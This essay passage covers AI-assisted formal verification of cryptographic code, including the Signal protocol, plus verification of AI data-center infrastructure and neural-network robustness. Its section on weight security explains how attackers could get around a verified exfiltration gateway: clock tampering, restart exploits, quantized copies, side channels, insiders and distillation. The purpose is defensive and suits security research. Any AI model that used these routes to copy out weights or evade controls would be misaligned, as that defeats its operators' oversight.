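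Three months later, *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) reported that a system called CryptoProver had produced a complete new proof of curve25519-dalek. The original proof had taken three people five months. CryptoProver started from descriptions of what the library's main functions should do and a fixed set of mathematical facts that it assumed without proof. It also verified a widely used implementation of the ChaCha20 cipher that nobody had verified before. It did not change the executable code in either case.

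*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) gives the clearest figures on cost. Aeneas translates programs written in Rust, a memory-safe language, into Lean. AI agents then proved about 5,100 theorems in 125,000 lines, and Claude Opus 4.6, a general-purpose model, completed most of the proofs. The researchers estimate the cost at a few dollars per line of Rust, roughly a hundredth of the $350 per line estimated for seL4.

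The comparison somewhat overstates how much AI saves. Cryptographic functions have published standards that define exactly what they must compute, while seL4's developers had to work out a specification for a whole kernel. The new figure also varies widely with the algorithm and the model, which suggests that it mainly counts the models' fees and leaves out much of the researchers' time. Even if the figure is too low by a factor of ten, the saving is large.

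### Signal's encryption

The largest result so far concerns the Signal protocol, which encrypts messages in Signal, WhatsApp and Google Messages. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that AI agents had proved key security properties of the code that implements it. The system, AlphaProof Code, runs on DeepMind's Gemini 4 Carbon model. DeepMind's researchers told ETV Bharat (*AlphaProof Code*, 2026) that the work took four weeks, and that the same task normally takes expert teams years. They did not say how much it cost.

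The engineers first set the scope and wrote instructions for agents that would write specifications, prove theorems or coordinate the other agents. The agents then described in Lean how memory works, how Linux runs a program, and what the instructions do in AArch64, Arm's 64-bit instruction set. People and models together turned Signal's security goals into specifications, and human experts reviewed every one. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports 1.2 million lines of Lean to reason about the protocol and another 5.3 million to show that the compiled program implements it. Finally, agents audited the work and marked one per cent of the code base for people to check.

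Because the proof is about the compiled program, nobody has to trust the compiler. But the proof applies only to that build, so the iPhone build of the same library and the library's next release each need a new proof.

The most exact accounts of the scope come from Clubic's *Et si l'IA pouvait prouver qu'un logiciel est sécurisé ?* and Libnanews' *Signal*:

| Part of the system | How the proof treats it |
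|---|---|
| PQXDH, the exchange that gives two people a shared secret | Proved |
| The Triple Ratchet, which keeps changing the keys during a chat | Proved |
| Low-level cryptographic functions | Assumed secure, code not checked |
| The processor and Linux | Described in Lean and taken on trust |
| Group chats, several devices per user, some protections against quantum computers | Left out |
| The rest of the Signal app; WhatsApp and Google Messages | Left out |

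For one-to-one chats, the team proved that outsiders can't read the messages, that each person is talking to the right partner, and that some protection remains if a key is stolen. The ratchet derives a new key for every message, so a thief can't use a stolen key to read earlier messages. New exchanges of key material also restore secrecy later, unless the thief still has access to the phone's secrets.

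Libnanews puts the specifications and the description of the machine at about 26,000 lines. Lean can't check whether these are correct, so people have to. They have only about one line to check for every 250 that Lean checks, but those 26,000 lines are still more than nine times the length of Amazon's authorization engine.

To test the specifications, the team put two long-fixed bugs back into a copy of the code. Both times, the system proved that the altered version was insecure. This is a good check on the specifications, which are the weak point of the loop, because the faulty code would have satisfied them if they had been too loose. But the team already knew about both bugs, so the test provides little evidence about whether the specifications would catch flaws that nobody has imagined.

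The four weeks also followed years of work by others. The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal’s encryption* notes that the team built on earlier verification by the Signal Foundation. Some of that work is part of Signal Shot, a project to verify the protocol and the whole app in Lean. Signal and two partners launched the project in April 2026, according to Infobae's *Google DeepMind usó IA para verificar matemáticamente la seguridad del cifrado* (2026). *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* (Bhargavan, 2025) recounts that the verification company Cryspen had earlier helped Signal analyse and improve PQXDH, then worked on the newest part of the ratchet from its design onwards.

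DeepMind's researchers call this the first time that anyone has verified the implementation of such a widely deployed protocol, with or without AI. But TLS is at least as widely deployed, and miTLS was a verified implementation of it, so the claim is true only if it refers to implementations that people actually run. Tom's Hardware concludes that Signal is safe, which doesn't follow because the proof leaves out most of the app.

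DeepMind's team found no new vulnerabilities in the parts it examined. In *Automated formal analysis of Signal's Double Ratchet*, Cheval, Jacomme and Richards (2026) studied the design of an older part of the ratchet, including out-of-order messages and every possible theft of keys. They reported attacks and fixes as well as proofs. The two results needn't conflict, because each depends on what an attacker can do in its formal model.

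Google has not disclosed the cost, so outsiders can't tell whether a bank could afford to do the same. The researchers said they spent most of their own time on specifications, and wrote that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove".

### Irving's forecasts for 2027

In June 2026 Geoffrey Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute, who co-wrote a survey of experts on the subject, gave three achievements each a more than 80 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2027: proofs that clang and gcc, the main open-source C compilers, are correct; a proof that Linux has no memory errors; and the verification of one whole chip. He added the caveat that AI would write part of the specifications.

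The compilers look like the most likely candidates for verification. A compiler has a short specification, and CompCert has already shown how to divide the proof by compiler pass. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how parallel coding agents moved CompCert from Rocq to Lean in six weeks. But the agents were translating a finished proof, and gcc optimizes more aggressively than CompCert. The caveat about specifications also applies here, since some of the bugs that Csmith found in CompCert were in its hand-written formal model of the hardware. An AI system can make the same kind of mistake when it writes such a model, and it would write far more specification.

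Verifying Linux is less plausible. The essay on cyber resilience capped the effort at 7,500 person-years, which is what Linux had taken to develop by 2008. It estimated that this might be enough to verify a program of about 100,000 lines without AI. If effort grows with the square of a program's size, a hundredfold speed-up would raise the limit only to about a million lines. Linux is 40 times larger than that, and it runs on many cores at once, which seL4's proof still doesn't cover.

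That arithmetic may not apply to Irving's forecast, because the formula comes from a proof of functional correctness and the forecast covers only memory safety. For many functions, a verifier can prove memory safety locally, from a short statement of which memory the function may access, so the effort might grow only in proportion to the amount of code. If it does, a hundredfold saving would make it possible to verify much more code. The essay forecast that AI would speed up the work by only three to ten times over the next few years, and the cryptographic results already make that look too low for at least one kind of code. Cade Metz of The New York Times also reports that startups including &Truth, Axiom and Logical Intelligence, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, are building AI systems to verify software. But none of the 2026 results involves code nearly as large or untidy as Linux, and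 80 per cent seems too high for a deadline so near.

The Signal proof assumes that the processor behaves correctly. A proof about the chip could replace that assumption with a theorem, which verifying software can't do. To stop attacks like Spectre, the chip proof would have to cover timing and the cache.

People disagree most about whether specifications will be adequate. The essay on funding points out that much of what old software should do exists only in emails, bug reports and the memories of people who have left. An AI system that rewrites such a program and proves the new version correct may drop behavior that a hospital depends on, because it was missing from the specification. Adam Chlipala, a computer scientist at MIT, replied that this matters less than it seems, because if engineers prove that a whole system meets a simple overall goal, the specifications of its internal parts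 become steps in the proof, and the checker exposes mistakes in them. Another commenter gave the example of a sandbox, a closed compartment for untrusted programs. Nobody knows how to specify all of Linux, but one line is enough to specify that "no program in the sandbox can write to any file outside of it".

This answer works well for security rules of that kind, and it makes Irving's caveat less worrying for memory safety. It works less well for software with a complicated purpose, such as a benefits system with decades of special cases. Someone has to decide which of the system's odd behaviors are bugs and which are required by law, and they can't do that by reviewing a specification too long for anyone to read. Swarat Chaudhuri of DeepMind wants people to keep making these decisions. He told Wired that he didn't want AI to generate both the goals and the proofs, which he compared to taking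 a test you wrote yourself.

Adoption may be less of an obstacle than it was for miTLS. CryptoProver and AlphaProof Code verified code that people already use, so nobody had to switch libraries. But a proof that finds no flaws doesn't immediately make users more secure. They benefit when a failed proof exposes a flaw and the fix reaches their machines, or when the proof stops a later change from adding a flaw.

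### Whether defenders gain faster than attackers

AI is also making flaws easier to find. Tan cites Anthropic's claim that its Claude Mythos Preview model found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and web browser, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD. Defenders can run such models on their own code, and some people believe the models will help defenders more than attackers. The essay on funding names the cryptographer Matthew Green as one of them, but argues against this view, at least for the near future.

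The essay reasons that an attacker needs only one flaw and can use it at once, while a defender has to write a fix and get it installed. That can take a long time where regulators control updates to medical devices or where a plant can't stop for maintenance. The essay also repeats a third-hand story from the vulnerability trade that when one firm finds a new flaw, a dozen others using the same models find it within a day or two. If that is right, attackers probably also know about flaws that defenders have found but not yet fixed.

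A proof of memory safety rules out a whole class of flaws at once, whereas even fast patching removes them one at a time while attackers use AI to look for the next. But a proof requires a specification, a formal semantics and a way to get fixes installed, none of which attackers need.

For most software in use in 2026, attackers are probably gaining faster than defenders. Defenders have the better prospects in small, widely shared components with a clear standard to prove against, which is why the early successes are in cryptography. The next candidates are somewhat larger. The essay on cyber resilience suggests SQLite, a database widely used in phones and applications, which has 156,000 lines of code. By the essay's formula, a full proof would take about 4,900 person-years by hand, or about 49 with a hundredfold speed-up.

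## Verifying the infrastructure that AI models run on

AI models run on servers with kernels, drivers and network connections like any others, so the proofs described so far can also protect parts of an AI data center. Engineers already have verified software for some jobs, such as checking access rules, but much less for the chips, drivers and serving software that handle the weights directly. The most promising approach is to leave those parts unverified, put a small verified boundary around them, and limit what can cross it.

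### From the chip to the access rules

Every answer from a model depends on several layers of hardware and software. AI chips, or accelerators, do the arithmetic, and firmware starts and manages them. A hypervisor divides a physical server into several virtual machines. Drivers let the operating system control the accelerators. A compiler turns the model's mathematical operations into numerical kernels, which are small programs that run on an accelerator and are unrelated to operating-system kernels. Serving software collects users' requests, runs the model and returns the answers. Operators usually encrypt the stored weights, so they also need a system to store and release the keys. A gateway connects these layers to the outside network, and access rules determine who may do what.

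| Layer | What an attacker gains there | A property engineers could specify |
|---|---|---|
| Chip and firmware | Unencrypted weights and prompts, or control over the model's answers | The chip runs only signed code and blocks other devices from its memory |
| Hypervisor | Every virtual machine on the server | No virtual machine can read or change another's memory |
| Drivers | Usually the whole operating system | The driver touches only the memory assigned to it |
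| Compiler and numerical kernels | Subtly wrong answers, or a hidden way to copy data | Each operation matches its mathematical definition within a stated error |
| Serving software | Other users' conversations, and often the weights | One user's data never affects another user's answers |
| Key storage | The means to decrypt a stolen copy of the weights | A key goes only to approved software on approved hardware |
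| Network gateway | A way to send the weights out | Only messages of a set form and volume may leave |
| Access rules | Whatever the rules protect | No request succeeds unless a rule allows it |

Attackers may want to alter a model's weights rather than steal them. Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* covers an attack that the security firm Eclypsium demonstrated on an Nvidia platform. Eclypsium's researchers altered a model's weights through the hardware that manages the server, and the model then generated advice that a user with chest pain should stay at home instead of going to the hospital. Formally verifying the serving software wouldn't have prevented this attack, because that software was working correctly.

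### Where verified parts exist

Verification is furthest along for access rules, which Amazon's verified authorization engine already applies. Engineers can use the seL4 microkernel to isolate virtual machines, but its proof doesn't cover running on several processor cores at once, as AI servers do. A gateway can be a small program that accepts a few fixed message formats, like the code that checked incoming commands on the HACMS quadcopter.

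For key storage, verified cryptography exists, but the system also has to decide when to release a key. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes one method, the Weight Custody Manifest, from a company called OPAQUE. It lets a developer send encrypted weights to a customer's data center and control which machines can decrypt them:

1. The software that will run the model asks a key broker for a challenge, a value that can be used only once.
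2. The processor, and the accelerator if required, signs a statement containing the challenge, a fingerprint of the running software, and an encryption key made for this launch. This step is called attestation.
3. The broker checks the signatures, whether anyone has revoked the certificates behind them, and whether the statement is fresh.
4. If everything matches the developer's conditions, the broker encrypts the key to the weights so that only this software can open it. Otherwise it sends nothing.

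Engineers could try to prove that a broker never releases a key unless every check passes. OPAQUE has published 91 tests, which provide less assurance than a proof and use synthetic hardware evidence. Even a full proof would have to assume that the chip's signing key is secret. An attacker who has extracted that key can sign false statements that pass every check, and researchers have documented physical attacks on chips of this kind.

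Attestation is part of confidential computing, in which the processor isolates a program and encrypts its data in memory so that even the server's administrator can't read it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic have described how to use confidential computing to protect both users' data and the model. It can make secrecy easier to prove, because secrecy no longer depends on the hypervisor and the host operating system, so engineers can leave them out of that proof's trusted computing base. But according to NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, the company's version doesn't cover vulnerabilities in the application. Serving software with a flaw like Heartbleed can still leak whatever is in its protected memory.

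*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes a large gap between demonstrations of confidential computing and production systems. For example, manufacturers have no common format for attestation, and operators struggle to investigate an incident inside a memory area designed to keep them out.

### Closed code, constant change and rounding

Much of the code in accelerator drivers and firmware is closed, so only the manufacturer could verify it, and it would have to update the proof for each new chip. Chip designs are secret too. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for data centers that should withstand attacks by the most capable states. It advises AI companies to approach chip makers while a chip is still being designed, because new security features take years. For now, it asks companies to test a sample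 of accelerators before accepting a delivery. It also notes that Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators depend on the server's main processor to isolate their memory, so a proof about the accelerator alone wouldn't be enough.

Numerical kernels are small enough to verify, but they are hard to specify because rounding makes a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Accelerators add thousands of numbers in whatever order is fastest, and that order can change with the chip, the compiler or the number of requests in progress.

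A kernel therefore can't meet a specification that demands the exact mathematical answer. Engineers can specify a maximum error instead, but they have to prove a bound for every operation and track how the errors build up from one operation to the next. They can also fix the order of the additions, which usually makes the kernel somewhat slower. The best poster award at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy went to work on verifying machine-learning programs with operators whose results are reproducible to the last bit.

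Rounding is less of a problem for memory safety, because the positions that a kernel reads from and writes to are normally whole numbers. Engineers could prove that a kernel accesses only its own memory without proving that its answers are accurate. But kernels that are harmless on their own can leak data when an attacker combines them. Thiergart and colleagues suggest allowing only fused kernels, which merge several operations into one program, and verifying that these can't leak data alone or in combination.

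Serving software is hard to verify because developers keep changing it to support new models and run them faster. Rounding also complicates its specification. The software processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order in which it adds numbers, which can change the rounded result. One user's request can therefore slightly change another user's answer, which violates the rule in the table that users must not affect each other. Engineers would have to keep the order the same regardless of the number of requests or write a weaker rule that permits rounding differences.

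### RAND's secure data center

RAND's August 2026 design avoids many of these obstacles by building the whole facility around a small set of functions. It is meant for running trained models and aims for Security Level 5, the top of the scale introduced in *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024). Thiergart and colleagues describe the attackers at that level as comparable to 1,000 experts spending years on an operation with a budget of up to $1 billion.

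The design divides the data center into strictly separate partitions, so attackers who break into one don't automatically gain access to the others. For instance, the software that reads strangers' messages can run in a different partition from the model's weights. HACMS used the same idea to keep a camera application away from a quadcopter's critical software.

Data diodes, hardware devices that carry data in only one direction, connect the partitions. In an optical diode, one end of a fiber has a light source and the other has only a sensor, so no software flaw can make data flow backwards. A model has to receive questions and send answers, so it needs a separate link for each direction. Attackers can't use the incoming link to take weights out, even if they control every computer behind it, so engineers can concentrate on securing the outgoing one.

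Ordinary network protocols don't work over a one-way link, because the receiver can't confirm that a message arrived or ask for it again. The partitions therefore need their own protocols, which RAND wants engineers to verify formally. These protocols can be much simpler than those on the open internet. If every message has a fixed format and a maximum length, the specification can require the receiver to discard any message that doesn't conform, as the heartbeat rule did.

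RAND proposes a "concept-to-circuit" method that includes only the features the data center needs and uses formal methods only for the components that need the highest assurance. In return, operators have to accept limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. These restrictions also make proofs more useful. A proof stays valid longer if nobody changes the software, and it has to cover fewer kinds of input if there are fewer connections. Guards and locks support the assumption that nobody has tampered with the hardware, which a proof about software can't establish.

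In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) made similar choices for defending an AI data center against attacks by a state. They recommended custom equipment, fixed software, no networking, as few people on site as possible, and a service that tolerates delays and interruptions. They also found that adding security controls to a general-purpose data center has "limited upside".

A company with a popular chatbot would find these restrictions hard to accept, because its users expect immediate answers and its engineers change the software constantly. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It says operators could build such a facility today with proven technologies, and it calls for detailed designs and prototypes next. The claim is plausible because diodes and small verified programs already exist, but a meaningful test of the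 facility's security would require attacking a finished prototype, as the Red Team attacked the HACMS vehicles.

### Which security controls a proof can support

Three weeks later, RAND published *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), which sets out 262 security controls against less extreme threats, namely organized cybercrime and insiders. The controls cover 31 kinds of attack that such people could feasibly carry out. RAND adapted them from SP 800-53, a general catalogue by the standards institute NIST, and expects companies to introduce them step by step within six to 12 months.

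Proofs can help with only some controls of this sort. The eight below come from Thiergart and colleagues' draft, which uses the same NIST catalogue, and from a separate RAND list for AI systems, not from the SL3 list itself:

| Control | What a proof could establish | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt the weights | The code computes the chosen cipher correctly | Decide who may use the keys |
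| Restrict access by role | The system refuses every request that the rules don't allow | Give each person the right role |
| Run only authorized software | The machine rejects programs without a valid signature | Decide which programs to sign |
| Isolate the machines that hold the weights | The gateway passes only permitted traffic | Check that nobody has connected another cable |
| Require two people for critical operations | The software demands two different credentials | Choose people who won't conspire |
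| Inspect hardware for tampering | Nothing | Open it, X-ray it or test it |
| Hold subcontractors to the same rules | Nothing | Write the contracts and check compliance |
| Keep cameras and microphones out of secure areas | Nothing | Search people and rooms |

Even a helpful proof depends on human decisions that it doesn't check, such as who should have access. This matters a great deal at SL3, because an insider may already have a valid role and credentials, and a verified access system would let that person in.

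The schedule also limits what companies can verify. Amazon needed four years to replace one authorization engine. AI has since made proofs faster, but a company with a year or less would do better to adopt components that others have already verified.

General-purpose controls may also miss problems specific to AI data centers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) treats these facilities as a distinct class of infrastructure because they hold so much value in one place, and it describes highly capable states and sophisticated insiders as likely threats. In July 2026, NIST published a draft of its own analysis of the gaps, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, which is voluntary for private companies.

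### A gateway that releases 10 GB a day

Suppose a model's weights take up 1 terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes, and every answer has to leave through a single gateway. Engineers want to prove that the gateway releases at most 10 GB a day. For two times *s* and *t*, measured in days, write sent(*s*, *t*) for the number of gigabytes that leave between them. The specification is:

∀ *s* < *t* : sent(*s*, *t*) ≤ 10 × (*t* − *s*)

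If a thief takes all 1,000 GB through the gateway, then 1,000 ≤ 10 × (*t* − *s*), so the theft takes at least 100 days. This is true even if attackers control every machine behind the gateway and hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers, because the gateway counts bytes regardless of what they contain.

The specification has to apply the limit to every period of time, or the limit can fail. Suppose it required only that the total sent since installation stay below 10 GB times the number of days. After 100 days with no data sent, a thief could send out the entire model at once. A counter that resets at midnight is better, but a thief could still send the first 10 GB just before one midnight and the last 10 GB just after another, which cuts the time to a little over 98 days.

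A gateway can enforce the limit with an allowance that grows steadily and shrinks with every message:

```
start with allowance = 0
before each message:
    add 10 GB × (days since the last update) to allowance
    if allowance is above 10 MB, set it to 10 MB
    if the message is larger than allowance, hold it
    otherwise subtract its size from allowance and send it
```

The proof that this works tracks the sum of the allowance and the total amount sent. Sending a message moves its size from the allowance to the total, so the sum stays the same. The sum grows only as time passes, by at most 10 GB a day. The allowance can't fall below zero, because the gateway holds any message larger than the allowance. So over any period, the gateway sends no more than the starting allowance, which is at most 10 MB, plus 10 GB for each day. The extra 10 MB is needed because a message has to leave in one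 piece, and it shortens the 100 days by about 86 seconds.

The proof assumes that the clock is right. An attacker who could set it forward would get more allowance. The proof also assumes that nobody can gain allowance by resetting the program. If the allowance started at 10 MB instead of zero, a thief who could restart the gateway every ten seconds could steal 1 TB in 100,000 restarts, which would take less than 12 days.

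Hardware can enforce a similar limit without a proof about software. Ten gigabytes a day is about 0.93 megabits a second, so a link that physically can't run faster than that caps daily transfers at the same amount. Thiergart and colleagues require a hardware limit of this kind around the machines that hold the weights, so that it still works when every other defense has failed. Operators then have to trust the link hardware instead of the program.

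Neither version can establish how low operators should set the limit. A thief who accepts a somewhat worse copy can store each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which shrinks the terabyte to 250 GB and the copying time to 25 days. The attackers that Thiergart and colleagues have in mind are also prepared to spend years. For the full terabyte to take three years to copy, the limit would have to be about 0.9 GB a day.

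Answers to users take up some of that volume too. At roughly six bytes a word, 10 GB a day is enough for about 1.7 million 1,000-word answers. That may suit a government office but not a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only if the weights are much larger than the legitimate output. They suggest saving volume by removing the model's intermediate reasoning before sending its answers out.

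### Ways around the gateway

The proof covers only the code of one gateway, so it doesn't rule out other routes, such as a backup line, a maintenance connection or a discarded disk. Thiergart and colleagues allow larger transfers on encrypted disks, which people would carry between sites. RAND (2024) advised AI companies to keep all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, which reduces the number of routes to check. Engineers can inspect the cables and disks separately.

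Side channels, such as power use and radio emissions, also bypass the gateway. The draft standard therefore requires shielding around the machines that hold the weights.

Insiders can take information much smaller than the weights. According to RAND's 2024 report on weights, an engineer can leave with a model's architecture, the structure that developers choose before training, simply by remembering it. A later RAND report identifies 44 ways to attack algorithmic insights. Limiting outgoing data to 10 GB a day would do almost nothing to protect these insights, because a detailed technical description might take up only a few megabytes.

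A customer can also copy some of a model's abilities without taking its weights through distillation, which means asking the model many questions and training another model on the answers. The gateway is supposed to release those answers, so distillation doesn't violate the specification. Limiting the answers enough to prevent distillation would probably make the service useless.

### When the settings are wrong

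Several incidents with AI agents in 2026 involved misconfigured test environments. A proof that isolation holds when the settings are correct can't prevent such incidents, because it gives no guarantee if someone leaves a connection open. Eclypsium's attack on AI hardware also requires certain security settings to be off.

Mistakes are more likely where several companies share the work. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* notes that NIST's draft divides responsibility among the data center's operator, its tenants and the owners of the models. The operator's proof that its hypervisor isolates tenants might assume that each tenant has closed its own maintenance connections, while the tenants assume that the operator has closed them.

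Engineers can reduce this risk by checking the configuration. They can write the requirement in logic, for example "no machine in the test network has a route to the internet", and have a solver check the network rules against it before every test. If the rules allow a route, the solver returns it as a counterexample. Attestation can then stop the test from starting if a machine's settings differ from the ones the engineers checked. The solver checks only the rules it is given, so engineers still have to look for undocumented connections.

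## What can be proved about a neural network

The proofs described so far don't cover what a model computes from its weights. A verified gateway, for example, enforces its limit whatever the model outputs. Researchers can also prove facts about a trained network itself, usually that small changes to one input can't change its answer. These proofs work for small networks and some medium-sized image classifiers, but they are far from covering a commercial language model.

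### Certified robustness

Christian Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that they could make an accurate image classifier give a wrong answer by changing pixels so slightly that people couldn't see the difference. An attacker could use this to make a car's vision system miss a pedestrian. Developers often train networks on such altered images, which makes attacks harder to find but doesn't prove that none remain.

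Certified robustness is a proof that a network's output does not change for any input within a stated distance of a given one. Suppose a network gives each input a score, and a positive score means that a certain label holds. Write *c* for the given input and ε for the distance, or radius. The specification is:

∀ *x* : distance(*x*, *c*) ≤ ε → score(*x*) > 0

Researchers usually define the distance as the largest change to any single number in the input, so the allowed inputs form a box around *c*. For a small color photo of 3,072 numbers, a radius of 1/255 means each number can change by up to one brightness level out of 255. If a network chooses among many labels, the proof has to show that the right label scores higher than each of the others.

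The heartbeat specification covered every message a server could receive, but this one covers only inputs close to one example. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) explain in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that nobody has a precise mathematical definition of the inputs a network will receive in use, so engineers approximate them with small regions around known examples. A certificate for one photo of a stop sign therefore gives no guarantee about photos outside that region.

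Engineers can write broader rules when the inputs have a clear physical meaning. ACAS Xu, a set of networks that advise pilots how to avoid collisions, takes five measurements, such as the distance to another aircraft and its speed. One rule is that the network must not output "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. The rule covers every combination of measurements that fits that description.

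### Sending a box through a network

A typical network is built from units that each compute a weighted sum and pass it through a simple function. The most common function is relu, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Take a network with two inputs and two such units:

score = relu(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + relu(*x*₁ + *x*₂) − 1

At the point (1, 0), the score is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the label holds. To find out whether it still holds when both inputs can move, a verifier can use interval propagation. It replaces each input with a range and works out the range of each later quantity in turn:

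| Quantity | Each input moves up to 0.1 | Each input moves up to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.6 to 1.4 |
| *x*₂ | −0.1 to 0.1 | −0.4 to 0.4 |
| *x*₁ − *x*₂ | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.2 to 1.8 |
| *x*₁ + *x*₂ | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.2 to 1.8 |
| Score, by intervals | 0.6 to 1.4 | −0.6 to 2.6 |
| Score, in fact | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.2 to 1.8 |

The ReLU step changes nothing because both sums stay positive. With a radius of 0.1, the score is at least 0.6, which certifies the label for infinitely many inputs with little more computation than running the network twice. With a radius of 0.4, the lower bound falls to −0.6 and the verifier can't certify the label, although the true minimum is 0.2, so the label always holds.

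The bound is too low because interval propagation doesn't account for both sums using the same *x*₂. The first sum reaches its minimum of 0.2 only when *x*₂ is 0.4, and the second only when *x*₂ is −0.4, so no input minimizes both. Interval propagation may fail to prove something true, but it can't prove something false, because its errors only make the bounds looser. In a deep network, these errors build up from layer to layer. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, says that methods of this family can make "stupid mistakes" but work well in practice.

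### Tighter bounds and smaller boxes

A verifier can avoid the mistake by keeping each quantity as a formula in the inputs instead of only a range. At a radius of 0.4, both sums are always positive, so each relu leaves its input unchanged. The *x*₂ terms then cancel, and the score is (*x*₁ − *x*₂) + (*x*₁ + *x*₂) − 1 = 2*x*₁ − 1. Since *x*₁ is at least 0.6, the lowest possible score is exactly 0.2.

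This becomes harder when a relu might be on or off. At a radius of 0.6, *x*₁ − *x*₂ ranges from −0.2 to 2.2, and no single straight line matches relu over that range. The verifier encloses relu between two lines. The upper line runs from (−0.2, 0) to (2.2, 2.2). At an input of 0, it allows an output of up to about 0.18, although relu gives 0. The lower line can be any line through the origin with a slope from 0 to 1, and some tools search for the slope that gives the best final bound. Researchers call such an enclosure a relaxation.

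If the bound is still too loose, the verifier can split the problem and bound each part separately, a method called branch-and-bound. For example, at the earlier radius of 0.4, it can use plain intervals but cut the range of *x*₂ into equal strips of width *w*. The lower bound on the score for each strip is then 0.2 − *w*. Two strips of width 0.4 give −0.2, four strips give 0, and eight strips of width 0.1 give 0.1, so the score is positive on all eight and the label is certified. If a property is false, the search can end with a counterexample instead. For instance, a radius of 0.6 includes the input (0.4, 0), which scores −0.2.

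Splitting the input ranges works when there are only a few inputs. For the photo with 3,072 numbers, halving every range once would produce 2^3072 boxes, a number with 925 digits. Verifiers for image networks therefore split on the relus, treating "on" and "off" as separate cases. In each case the relu is a straight line, so its relaxation error disappears. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the best tools combine linear bounds with branch-and-bound and run both on graphics processors.

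### Why exact verification is NP-complete

A network with 1,000 undecided ReLUs has up to 2^1,000 on/off combinations. A well-designed verifier can skip most of them, but probably not in every case. According to *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that verifying such properties is NP-hard, or at least as hard as SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true.

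A short construction shows why. Give the network one input for each variable in the formula, with 0 for false and 1 for true, and let every input range from 0 to 1. For each input *x*, add this term to the score:

*x* − relu(2*x* − 1)

It is zero when *x* is 0 or 1 and positive anywhere in between. Then add a term for each clause of the formula. For the clause "*a* or not *b* or *c*", the term is

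relu(*b* − *a* − *c*)

When the inputs are all 0 or 1, this equals 1 if *a* and *c* are false and *b* is true, which is the only assignment that violates the clause, and 0 otherwise. No term is ever negative, so the total score is zero only if every input is a proper truth value and every clause holds. A verifier that proves the score is positive across the whole box (center 0.5, radius 0.5) has therefore proved that the formula has no solution. Any fast method for certifying robustness would also solve SAT quickly, and nobody has found a method that does so for every formula.

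Finding a violation is also no harder than SAT, in the technical sense. Once we know which ReLUs are on and which are off in a counterexample, only linear inequalities remain, and computers can solve those quickly. Because the problem is both at least as hard as SAT and no harder, it is NP-complete.

This worst-case result implies that any exact verifier will probably take exponentially long on some networks, but not that these include the networks people want to verify. SAT solvers have the same worst-case limit, yet engineers use them on software every day. At VNN-COMP, the field's yearly competition, one set of problems consists of SAT formulas with up to 100 variables that its designer turned into networks much as above. Four tools solved all 100 problems.

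The result also applies only to exact methods, which researchers call complete because they always reach an answer given enough time. Interval propagation is incomplete because it may return "unknown", which allows it to run quickly on any network.

### Adding noise to the input

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network's insides altogether. The engineer adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the network on each copy, and takes the most common label. This procedure is itself a classifier, the "smoothed" one. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that its label can't change within the radius

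R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the normally distributed noise. *p*A is the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and *p*B is the probability that it gets the second most common. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, because a normally distributed value has a 90 per cent chance of being less than 1.28 standard deviations above its mean.

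Suppose σ is 0.5, *p*A is 0.9 and *p*B is 0.1. Then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. This radius is a straight-line distance over all the inputs together. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker could change all 3,072 numbers of a small photo by about three brightness levels each, or a few of them by much more, and stay within this radius.

The formula is a theorem, but the guarantee is statistical because engineers must estimate *p*A and *p*B from samples. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, they can conclude with 99.9 per cent confidence only that *p*A is at least 0.993. A company that certified a million images at that confidence level should expect up to 1,000 of the certificates to be based on a wrong estimate.

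Smoothing works on networks of any size because it uses only their outputs. But it requires running the network many times for each input, and the guarantee doesn't apply to the original network without the noise. More noise allows a larger radius but also hides details the network needs to answer correctly.

### What the 2026 competition measured

The organizers of VNN-COMP run every tool on cloud machines of equal cost, with fixed time limits. A tool solves a problem if it proves the property or finds a counterexample. Eleven teams entered in 2026, and the main track had 24 sets of problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 16 sets for the previous year.

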